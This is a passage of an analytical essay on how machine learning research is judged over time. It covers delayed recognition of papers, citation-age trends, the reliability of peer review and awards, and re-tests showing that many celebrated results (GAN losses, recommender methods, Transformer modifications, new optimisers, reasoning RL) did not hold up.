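Chance alone is unlikely to explain those extremes. Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among some 385,000 physics papers, keeping each paper's total but scrambling the timing. The highest *B* after shuffling was 30, whereas one of the real papers had a *B* of 1,722. A simulation in which papers gain citations in proportion to the number they already have also produced much smaller values than the real data.

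### Counts in computing

In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) used the same rule to count sleeping beauties in three broad areas. To qualify, a paper from 1980 to 1994 had to average at most one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. There were 389 in physics, 265 in chemistry, and 367 in engineering and computer science. Under other settings of the rule, the physics count ranged from 0 to 3,994.

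The 367 came from 1,155,532 papers that had already slept for ten years, not from everything published in the area. About 1 in 3,100 of the neglected papers in engineering and computer science therefore awoke, compared with 1 in 2,700 in physics and 1 in 4,400 in chemistry. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed papers stay that way "simply because they are not interesting". He is probably right, though citation counts can't confirm it.

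Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, asked instead how many successful papers had once been neglected. They took 178,383 computer science papers with at least 20 citations by 2011 and smoothed each paper's yearly citation counts. They called a paper a sleeping beauty if its smoothed count stayed below 20% of its peak throughout its first ten years, and 5,086 papers (2.85%) qualified. Two earlier methods, applied to the same papers, identified 38,570 and 169,209 sleeping beauties. Only 465 of the 38,570 were also among the 5,086.

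| Count | Papers considered | Sleeping beauties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues, five-year neglect | about 450,000 from 1980 | 16 | 0.004% |
| Glänzel and colleagues, three-year neglect | about 450,000 from 1980 | 60 | 0.013% |
| Van Raan, deep sleep of ten years | about 1,000,000 from 1988 | 48 | 0.005% |
| Van Raan, deep or lighter sleep of ten years | about 1,000,000 from 1988 | 359 | 0.036% |
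| Dey and colleagues, own method | 178,383 with at least 20 citations | 5,086 | 2.85% |
| Dey and colleagues, one earlier method | the same 178,383 | 38,570 | 22% |
| Dey and colleagues, another earlier method | the same 178,383 | 169,209 | 95% |

A method that labels 95% of well-cited papers as sleeping beauties is of little use. The 2.85% figure is more relevant than the tiny shares above it to the claim that important ideas take years to be recognised, because it excludes most of the papers that never mattered. The share seems to be higher still among the most cited papers. Dey and colleagues report that a quarter of the sleeping beauties had 100 or more citations, compared with just under 11% of the whole collection, so at least 6% of the papers with 100 or more citations had slept for a decade. Papers published after about 2001 could not qualify by 2011, so the figure should be higher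 again among older papers.

Dey and colleagues also tried to spot sleeping beauties early. They tested a classifier on 2,300 sleeping beauties from 1960 to 1980 and 2,300 other papers from the same period, using information available in 1980. Of the papers it picked, 73% were sleeping beauties (its precision), and it found 45% of the sleeping beauties in the test (its recall). With information up to 1995, precision rose to 80% and recall to 65%.

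They describe the 1980 result as prediction immediately after publication, but the oldest papers had been out for twenty years by then. The most informative clue was how widely a paper's citations were already spread across sub-fields, which nobody can know when the paper is published. The even split also makes the task too easy. In a more realistic set of 1,000 well-cited papers, about 28 would be sleeping beauties. With the same error rates, the classifier would correctly identify 13 of them but also wrongly select about 160 other papers, so its precision would be about 7%.

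There is no good count for machine learning alone. Dey and colleagues found that 0.23% of papers in machine learning and pattern recognition combined became sleeping beauties, compared with 0.69% in algorithms and theory. Their data stop in 2011, a year before AlexNet revived interest in neural networks, so the figure leaves out the field's best-known case of delayed recognition. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024), which looks at citation curves in statistics, adds an example but not a rate. It classes the 1996 paper on the lasso as a sleeping beauty. The lasso, now a standard tool in machine learning, fits a model while setting the weights of unhelpful variables to zero.

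### How quickly machine learning stops citing older papers

There is better evidence on the age of the papers that machine learning researchers cite. If researchers rarely read old papers, a neglected paper is less likely to be recognized later. Singh, Rungta and colleagues, in *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), examined about 71,500 natural language processing papers and found that 62% of the papers cited in them came from the preceding five years. The typical age of a cited paper rose from 1990 to 2014 and then started to fall.

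Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found the same fall across AI in papers posted to the preprint server arXiv. In machine learning, the mean age of references fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 7.6 in 2022, and the median fell from 7 to 4. In one branch of mathematics, the mean rose from 14.9 to 17.2. They also report that only 4.9% of machine learning references in 2022 were ten or more years old, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures because those references would have to average more than fifty years old.

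Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to growth in the number of papers rather than to researchers forgetting older work. Machine learning submissions in their data rose from 696 in 2013 to 13,754 in 2022, doubling about every two years. At that pace, roughly half of all papers are less than two years old, so someone who picked references at random would mostly cite recent work. The actual median is higher, at four years. Some of the growth came from researchers moving to arXiv, but *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) gives a similar doubling time of two to three years.

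*Citation Amnesia* reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that citation age in language processing fell 12.8% from its peak, or 10.4% after adjusting for the number of papers. But the adjustment divides citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, so the adjusted figure would fall if a field grew while its citing habits stayed the same. It therefore can't rule out growth as the cause. The same study found that in computer science between 2010 and 2020, citation age tended to be lower in years with more papers (a correlation of −0.54), as the growth explanation predicts. Growth probably accounts for much of the shift, so the shift is weak evidence that the field has become worse at recognising old ideas.

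### What distorts the counts

Growth in the literature can also make a paper look like a sleeping beauty even if its share of citations never rises. According to Rangarajan and Krishnan, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987, with about 11 references each. In 2024 it accepted about 4,500, with about 55 each. The total number of references rose from around 1,000 to around 250,000. A 1987 paper that received a constant 0.1% of them every year would have gone from 1 citation a year to about 250. If the growth had been smooth, its *B* would be about 260, well inside the top 1% of the papers that Ke and colleagues studied.

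Fixed thresholds also have the opposite problem. As van Raan points out, a paper is less likely to go unnoticed when more papers could cite it. One citation a year from a field of 4,500 papers is much deeper neglect than one from a field of 100, but both count the same under a fixed threshold. Comparing a paper with its own peak, as Dey and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the peak grows with the field. Ke and colleagues themselves warn against comparing coefficients between disciplines or between papers of different ages.

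Preprints make it unclear when to start measuring the delay. A machine learning paper may circulate for a year and collect citations before a conference publishes it, so its delay in recognition looks shorter when measured from formal publication. *Citation Amnesia* suggests that preprint servers have also drawn citations towards recent work by making it available immediately.

Citation counts also depend on the database. On one day in September 2025, Mir and Ausloos found 45 citations to Garfield's 1980 article in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar. Van Raan's area counts rely on journal categories, but machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Nguyen and Eger found that Semantic Scholar, the database they used, sometimes missed references or assigned them to the wrong paper. It seemed to do so more often for older publications, whose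 records are needed to detect long delays in recognition.

A paper's citation history can also differ from the history of its idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, has one of the highest coefficients Ke and colleagues found, with an awakening in 2002. But Harold Hotelling had developed and named the method in 1933, and statisticians used it for decades while hardly anyone cited Pearson. Dey and colleagues list a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a noisy signal, and link its awakening to a 1990 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers were already using the algorithm in the 1970s to decode signals from spacecraft. Backpropagation is the opposite case. A search for sleeping papers could easily miss its whole delay, because Linnainmaa's thesis was not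 a journal article and researchers were quick to read the 1986 paper.

Finally, some ideas become so familiar that people stop citing them, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Few researchers who train a network with backpropagation today cite the 1986 paper. The missing citations make a universally accepted idea look as though it is fading, and they lower the late peak that *B* depends on. There seems to be no good estimate of how large this effect is in machine learning. Searching the full text of papers for a method's name, as Wang and colleagues did for the LSTM, finds uses that lack a citation, but it works only once the method has a settled name.

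## Do reviewers, prizes and early citations predict what lasts?

By the time a machine learning paper is a year or two old, reviewers have scored it, a conference may have given it a prize, and other researchers have started to cite it. If these early signals predicted which work lasts, nobody would need to wait decades to reward good ideas. Most tests of these signals use later citations to measure what lasted, so they have the same faults as citation counts.

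### Two committees, one set of papers

As programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers, compared with about 37% if they had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate.

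To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each review score as a sum:

score = quality all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for leniency, half of the remaining variation was one reviewer's personal opinion.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers and got much the same result. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. They had particular trouble agreeing on the best work: one chose 29 papers to highlight in talks and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

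Decisions can still be informative when committees disagree. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references. They argue that if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper isn't rejected every time.

### Review scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for its submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and log citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers are better at identifying poor papers than good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

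The near-zero figure probably makes the reviewers look worse than they were. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) attributes it to restricted range. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, so the differences between them are small and largely noise. Similarly, height might predict little about success among professional basketball players, although it matters a great deal for becoming one. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) has the same limitation, since it also looked only at accepted papers. It found weak positive correlations between scores and citations at most venues and a negligible one at NeurIPS.

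Reviewers in 2014 also answered a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers correlated at 0.16 with later citations. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects clear writing, which also makes a paper easier to cite. A system rewarded for pleasing such reviewers might learn to write clearly without learning to choose better ideas.

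The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers can study the whole range of scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined 126 ICLR submissions. The ten with the highest human review scores included 5 of the 13 most cited, compared with an average of 1 if the ten were picked at random. This is the most favourable result for reviewers, but the sample is small and excludes papers that were never published or posted online. An earlier version of the analysis, which used citation counts from a different source, found a much weaker relationship between scores and citations.

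Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found the least favourable result for reviewers, using 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Huang measured how far the work after a paper moved away from the work before it, rather than counting citations. Review scores had essentially no correlation with this measure. The correlations cover only accepted papers, so restricted range may again have weakened them, but accepted and rejected papers also had almost the same average on the measure.

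The measure picks out highly cited papers fairly well, but it places a well-known paper on diffusion models, which won an ICLR best-paper award, at only the 26th percentile. The result is therefore not strong evidence against reviewers. They look better in Huang's own citation data, where rejected papers that had come close to acceptance had a median of about 9 citations, compared with about 5 for clear rejections.

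More worryingly, Huang found that reviewers' errors had a pattern. Relative to the same measure of influence, reviewers overrated papers on fashionable subjects such as text-to-video generation and underrated papers on quantum machine learning and safe reinforcement learning. If the measure is accurate here, averaging more reviews would not correct this bias.

Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers miss. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked people who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank their own, and counted citations over 16 months. Among authors with several accepted papers, the papers they ranked first averaged 27 citations and those they ranked last averaged 14. When the same authors' papers were ranked by final review score instead, the top papers averaged 26 citations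 and the bottom ones 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

Authors may promote their favourite papers more, which would raise those papers' citations regardless of merit. Su and colleagues controlled for self-citations and early preprints, but that doesn't rule out the effect of talks and publicity. Authors are also not very consistent judges. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors comparing their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

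### Famous rejections

The LSTM paper is one of several important papers that reviewers first rejected. Tomas Mikolov recalls that in 2013 ICLR rejected the original word2vec paper, which introduced a method for representing words as lists of numbers. Jeff Dean recalls that NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

Stories about important papers being rejected can't show how often this happens. A conference that turns away thousands of papers a year will reject some important ones even if its reviewers are good at their job. People also have little reason to tell stories about papers that deserved rejection, or about important papers that reviewers accepted at once. And the rejected manuscript may have been worse than the version we now admire.

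A rejection also doesn't necessarily delay recognition by much. NeurIPS accepted a second word2vec paper later in 2013, and researchers quickly adopted the method. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 rejected papers and found that 427 had appeared at other venues, often soon after being rejected.

Estimates of how many rejected papers later reappear elsewhere differ widely. Huang reports that 71% of rejected ICLR submissions never reappeared on arXiv or in any other indexed venue. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, matched 70% of rejected ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 to a later record. The second figure is more believable, because Huang's own analysis includes influence scores for 13,716 rejected papers, which is hard to reconcile with only 7,167 having reappeared.

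### The first years of citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a model that predicts a paper's future citations from its early ones. It assumes that papers with many citations attract more, that every paper's novelty eventually fades, and that papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly the community responds to them. Together these give the total number of citations after *t* years:

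*c*(*t*) = *m* × (e<sup>*λ*Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)</sup> − 1)

Here *λ* is the paper's relative fitness, *μ* sets how long the paper takes to collect most of its citations, and *σ* sets how spread out those citations are over time. Φ rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, and *m* is a constant set at 30. The paper's final citation total is therefore 30 × (e<sup>*λ*</sup> − 1), which depends only on its fitness.

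Suppose two papers both have *σ* = 1. The first has a fitness of 1 and matures over about 5 years, and the second has a fitness of 3 and matures over about 13. Both have 19 citations after five years, but the first will end with 52 and the second with 573. The only early clue is the timing of those 19 citations. After two years, the first paper had 6 and the second had 3. With numbers this small, a few chance citations could easily hide the difference.

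Wang and colleagues tested the model on physics papers from the 1960s. Using five years of citations, they predicted a range for each paper's total after thirty years, and 93.5% of the papers fell within the predicted range. But they found that early and late citations, which correlate for most papers, don't correlate for the papers that are cited most in the long run. They acknowledge that the model cannot predict delayed impact, such as the surge of citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks four decades after publication.

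Reia and Fontanari (2021), in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, tracked citations to 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968 for fifty years. They sorted the papers into four groups by the shape of their citation history. The slowest group, with 374 papers, received only 7% of its citations in the first two years, and its citation counts at that point looked no different from those of the other groups. About 60% of these papers ended up among the most cited tenth of the whole sample, making up nearly half of that tenth.

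Even with ten years of data, the 2013 model's predictions for the slowest group were off by about 40% on average. Reia and Fontanari conclude that early citation counts are "not useful evaluative tools" because they don't identify the papers that will be highly cited.

That claim goes further than their evidence. By year ten, the slowest group had a higher median count than the others, so the early counts were somewhat informative. Their sample also included only papers with at least 10 citations in their first five years, about a fifth of those published. Comparing only papers that started well makes early citations look less informative, just as comparing only accepted papers does for review scores. But the same cutoff also excluded sleeping beauties, the papers whose later success is hardest to predict from early citations.

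The two studies are compatible. A model can be right about 93.5% of papers and still fail on the most important ones, because the 6.5% it gets wrong could include the entire top 1%.

### Prizes

A test-of-time award honours a paper for its lasting influence, usually about ten years after publication. The Association for Computational Linguistics also gives one after 25 years. These awards come too late to be early signals, but they can be used to check whether citations measure lasting importance.

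Mohapatra, Maiti and colleagues (2019), in *Go Wide, Go Deep*, compared each of 40 award-winning computer science papers with the most cited papers from the same venue and year. Ten years after publication, 25 of the 40 had the most citations. This overstates how far awards and citations agree independently, because some award committees start from citation counts. The information retrieval conference SIGIR, for example, nominates its five most cited papers.

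*CausalCite* (Kumar, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared 72 test-of-time award winners with 720 randomly chosen papers from the same conferences and years. Winning had a correlation of 0.49 with citation count and 0.64 with the study's own measure, which estimates how much better a paper's follow-up work did than similar work that didn't build on that paper.

In *Crystal*, Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) had a language model judge how much each citing paper relied on the work it cited. The model rated fewer than a fifth of the citations as high-impact. Three test-of-time winners in computational linguistics ranked first, fourth and fourth in their publication years by number of high-impact citations. Some papers that ranked higher won nothing. But three winners is a tiny sample, and the list of 1996 conference papers mistakenly includes a 1999 psychology article that was not eligible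 for the award.

Best-paper awards are an early signal because committees choose the winners around the time of the conference, but the evidence on them is limited. Kumar and colleagues compared 74 best papers with 370 others from the same conferences and found a correlation of 0.35 between winning an award and their measure of influence. Best papers therefore tend to have more influence than the average accepted paper, though publicity from the prize may explain some of the difference.

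The gap between 0.35 and 0.64 understates how much harder it is to choose well in advance than in hindsight. The best papers made up a larger share of their sample than the test-of-time winners did of theirs, which raises the correlation for any given difference between winners and other papers. After adjusting for this, the test-of-time winners' lead over other papers was about three times the best papers' lead, measured in standard deviations.

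### The average paper and the rare important one

A weak signal can help in choosing among many papers and still miss most of the important ones. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions and accepts the 2,500 with the highest scores. If scores have a correlation of 0.2 with eventual importance, and both follow bell curves, the conference would accept about 44 of the 100 most important papers and reject the other 56. Choosing at random would get about 25 of them accepted. With a correlation of 0.5, the conference would accept about 77 of the 100.

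The real figures may be worse, because this calculation assumes that the signal is equally reliable at every level. Reviewers in 2014 seemed to be better at telling poor papers from middling ones than good papers from great ones, and early citations are least reliable for the papers that eventually receive the most citations. A system trained on either signal would probably learn to avoid weak ideas before it learned to recognise exceptional ones.

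How much that matters depends on how concentrated value is in a few papers. In the 2023 data from Su and colleagues, one paper received 979 citations, more than 4% of the total for all 1,527 papers. Its authors had ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers gave it a 5 out of 10, lower than the others, and the conference accepted it only as a poster.

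## How often do celebrated machine learning results fail to hold up?

Early judges overlook some good ideas, and they also praise results that later disappoint. Anyone designing a reward for research taste has to worry about both mistakes. A result can "fail" in at least four senses:

- Other researchers can't reproduce it.
- They can reproduce it, but an older method does just as well once somebody tunes it properly.
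- The gain shrinks or vanishes in other code or in larger models.
- The method worked, and a better one later replaced it.

A result that nobody can reproduce may never have been real. Counting a method as a failure just because a later one replaced it would treat ordinary progress as error, since the earlier method may have been a real advance.

### Two celebrated methods that faded

Layer-by-layer pretraining worked and was then replaced. In 2006, when networks with many layers were very hard to train, Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around the problem by training the first layer on its own to model unlabelled data, then training a second layer on the first one's outputs, and so on. They adjusted the whole network together only at the end. Training the layers one at a time gave the network much better starting weights than random ones, and it helped bring researchers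 back to deep networks.

Most researchers who used layer-by-layer pretraining had stopped within about six years of the 2006 result. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio reported that networks built from a simpler kind of unit did as well without pretraining when there was plenty of labelled data, and AlexNet did not use it in 2012. The 2006 result was still correct, and part of the idea came back in GPT and BERT, which also learn from unlabelled data first but train all their layers at once.

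Capsule networks fared less well. A capsule is a group of units whose joint output describes whether an object is present and how it is positioned. Each capsule predicts what the capsules above it should output. In a step called routing, the network strengthens the connections where these predictions agree. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working version in 2017. It misclassified 0.25% of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for their conventional network, and it did well on overlapping digits. The press covered capsules as a possible successor to convolutional networks.

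Even in the original paper, seven capsule networks voting together misclassified 10.6% of small colour photographs, when the best conventional networks misclassified about 3%. The paper's main new idea was routing, a way of setting the strengths of connections between capsules. But in 2019 Inyoung Paik, Taeyeong Kwak and Injung Kim tested five routing methods and found that they often did worse than setting the strengths uniformly or at random.

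But Paul Barham and Michael Isard argued in the same year that capsules ran badly on existing software and chips because engineers had optimised those systems for standard networks. Capsules could therefore still be a neglected good idea, although their weak results on harder images make that less likely.

### Random seeds and different code

In deep reinforcement learning, chance affects both the neural network's starting weights and the actions it tries. Researchers control this chance with a number called the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran a well-known algorithm, TRPO, ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two resulting learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms.

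There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this p-value overstates the evidence if they picked a striking split after seeing the results. Their warning was still relevant to the field's usual practice, since *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

The choice of code mattered even more. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on the same robot with the same settings, and the average final scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compared a new method with the weakest of these could report a large gain without having improved on TRPO. Results also depended on the task. When Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms, DDPG had the highest average score on the running robot and the lowest on a hopping one.

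These experiments show that the usual evidence was too weak to separate real advances from luck, but they don't prove that any particular published advance was false. PPO, another of the four algorithms, later became a standard way to train language models on human feedback.

### Older methods, properly tuned

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN paper in 2014, researchers proposed many new loss functions, the formulas that define what each network is trained to do. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared five of these and the two from the 2014 paper on four sets of images. They used the same network design throughout and searched over each method's settings, such as how fast it learns. With a long enough search, nearly all the methods reached similar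 scores. The researchers found no evidence that any of them consistently beat a loss function from the 2014 paper.

They held the network design fixed, so this doesn't rule out progress in other parts of GANs. A follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), found that most variations in one popular family of designs brought only marginal gains. But it recommended combining the 2014 loss with spectral normalisation, a later technique that limits how much the second network's output can change when a picture changes slightly, so at least one of the newer ideas had held up.

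Recommender systems suggest products or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 recommendation algorithms from leading conferences and could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar histories had liked, could often beat 6 of those 7. In an extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods. None of the complex neural methods was consistently better than existing techniques that also learn from data.

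The 11 algorithms that the first study couldn't reproduce are harder to interpret. A result can be impossible to reproduce because it was wrong or because the code or data needed to check it is missing.

The clearest account of how an apparent advance can arise comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and is useful for image search. Researchers had often reported more than doubling the performance of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 loss functions, plus one combined with a way of choosing training pairs. The researchers gave every method the same network and the same amount of tuning, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

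| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 68.1% (the same method) |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The percentages measure how often the nearest image was of the right kind. The newer methods raised that rate by three or four percentage points on two of the datasets and did not improve it on the third.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the inflated gains to a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in each training batch. In a batch of 32 images, it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later researchers copied the resulting low scores instead of running the old method themselves. Some also compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one. On the bird images, the stronger network was 7.6 points ahead before any metric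 learning. Most researchers also chose their settings using the test results, which makes a method look better than it would on new images.

### Transformer modifications in other code

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, but most users have ignored them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained a model with each change, keeping its size or computation close to that of a baseline with 223 million weights, and tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement.

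Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or originated in the same codebase. This suggests that some gains depend on code details that nobody thinks to report.

The modifications might have done better with different settings, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one of them, the Universal Transformer. Only 2 improved on its first result, and neither matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

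The re-test, a controlled comparison at a modest model size, identified several ideas that lasted. SwiGLU, a small change to the calculation inside each layer, and RMS normalisation, a simpler way of keeping the numbers in a network at a steady size, both passed and are now standard in open language models. Mixtures of experts also passed, years before they became common in the largest models.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications. They trained models of 1.2 billion weights on about 23 billion tokens (pieces of text) each and compared their average accuracy on 12 tests. Across three runs of the unmodified baseline with different random seeds, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Seven of the modifications scored within two standard deviations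 of the baseline.

If you test 19 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look significant. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues were left with two improvements, worth 0.9 and 0.7 points, and five changes that made the model worse. When they tried both improvements in models of 3 billion weights, training with one of them, HybridNorm, broke down with all three seeds.

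Their other results at 3 billion weights are more encouraging than the title suggests. They retrained seven modifications that had beaten the baseline in the smaller models, most of them by too little to survive the correction. All seven beat the larger baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, at least as much as before. The baseline was trained only once at this size, so an unusually low score in that run could have made all seven look better than they are. But if scores varied between runs about as much as in the smaller models, chance alone would be unlikely to produce gaps this large. Some of these modifications may therefore be real improvements that the first test was too small to confirm.

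Researchers who re-test a method can also underrate it by implementing it badly. Zhao and colleagues left out part of one modification, HyperConnections, because their shared code couldn't accommodate it, and then found that the incomplete version made the model worse. They also used the same settings for every method, which disadvantages any method that needs different ones.

### Optimisers and the size of the model

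Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam, but researchers have repeatedly reported that a newer optimiser (a rule for adjusting the weights) trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They estimated the speed-up as

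speed-up = training data AdamW needs to reach a given error / training data the new optimiser needs

If AdamW needs 28 billion tokens to get as far as a rival gets with 20 billion, the rival's speed-up is 1.4.

Much of the reported advantage came from a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had used the same AdamW settings as their baseline, and Wen and colleagues made training up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The best alternatives, including Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. They were 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast in the largest, where they no longer improved scores on other language tasks. Wen and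 colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion weights.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute this decline. They argue that the speed-up shrinks when researchers adjust the settings wrongly as models grow. Using their own rules for scaling the learning rate and a related setting, they kept Muon, SOAP and a third optimiser, Shampoo, close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. The advantage quickly vanished with incorrect scaling.

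Small differences in tuning could explain much of the gap, because a 2% change in a language model's error can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated computing power needed. At that rate, a difference of just over 1% in error would account for the gap between speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1. Wen and colleagues chose most of the settings for their largest models using a formula fitted to smaller ones, and they checked the formula with a full search at the largest size only for AdamW. If the formula worked less well for Muon than for AdamW, they would have underestimated Muon's speed-up. The two groups also used different data, and Wen and colleagues measured the speed-up of 1.1 in models trained for much longer than usual for their size.

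Another re-test, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that re-test's smaller training batches. Re-tests can therefore contradict each other for the same reasons the original papers did.

There is strong evidence that the claimed twofold speed-ups were exaggerated, but much weaker evidence that the remaining gain disappears in large models. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. That isn't a controlled comparison, but it counts against the prediction that Muon stops being useful at 7 billion weights.

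### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In 2025, after the success of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, many groups reported that reinforcement learning had made small language models much better at mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-tested these models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), using the same software, hardware and scoring for each.

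AIME 2024, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the seed used to generate answers, the standard deviation of scores on such tests ranged from 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computing clusters could change its score by up to 8 points.

Results on the smallest tests are averages of ten runs. The table shows some models built on the same small model, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written-out solutions.

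| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the re-test found no statistically significant improvement. Of eight such models developed for accuracy, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across the tests. Two others improved modestly on the 2024 questions, but the gains did not carry over to the 2025 ones.

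Reinforcement learning did better on models that had not yet learned from worked solutions. It raised the score of one model with 7 billion weights from 64% to between 77% and 79% on 500 mathematics problems. But the version that the model's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 83%. Ordinary instruction training did at least as well for most of these models, though Open Reasoner Zero was a clear exception.

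Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that training on worked solutions is more reliable than reinforcement learning. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the small models were copying what that method had already achieved. Although the re-test is good evidence against many reported gains in small models, it is weak evidence against reinforcement learning for reasoning in general.

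A second challenge concerned why the training worked. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that rewarding one model at random raised its score on the same 500 problems by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. They found that this effect did not carry over to some other families of models. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared kinds of reward on a newer model, using logic problems and the same training budget for each. Rewarding correct answers improved the model's performance on other tasks, but rewarding it at random or only for correct formatting did not reproduce those gains.

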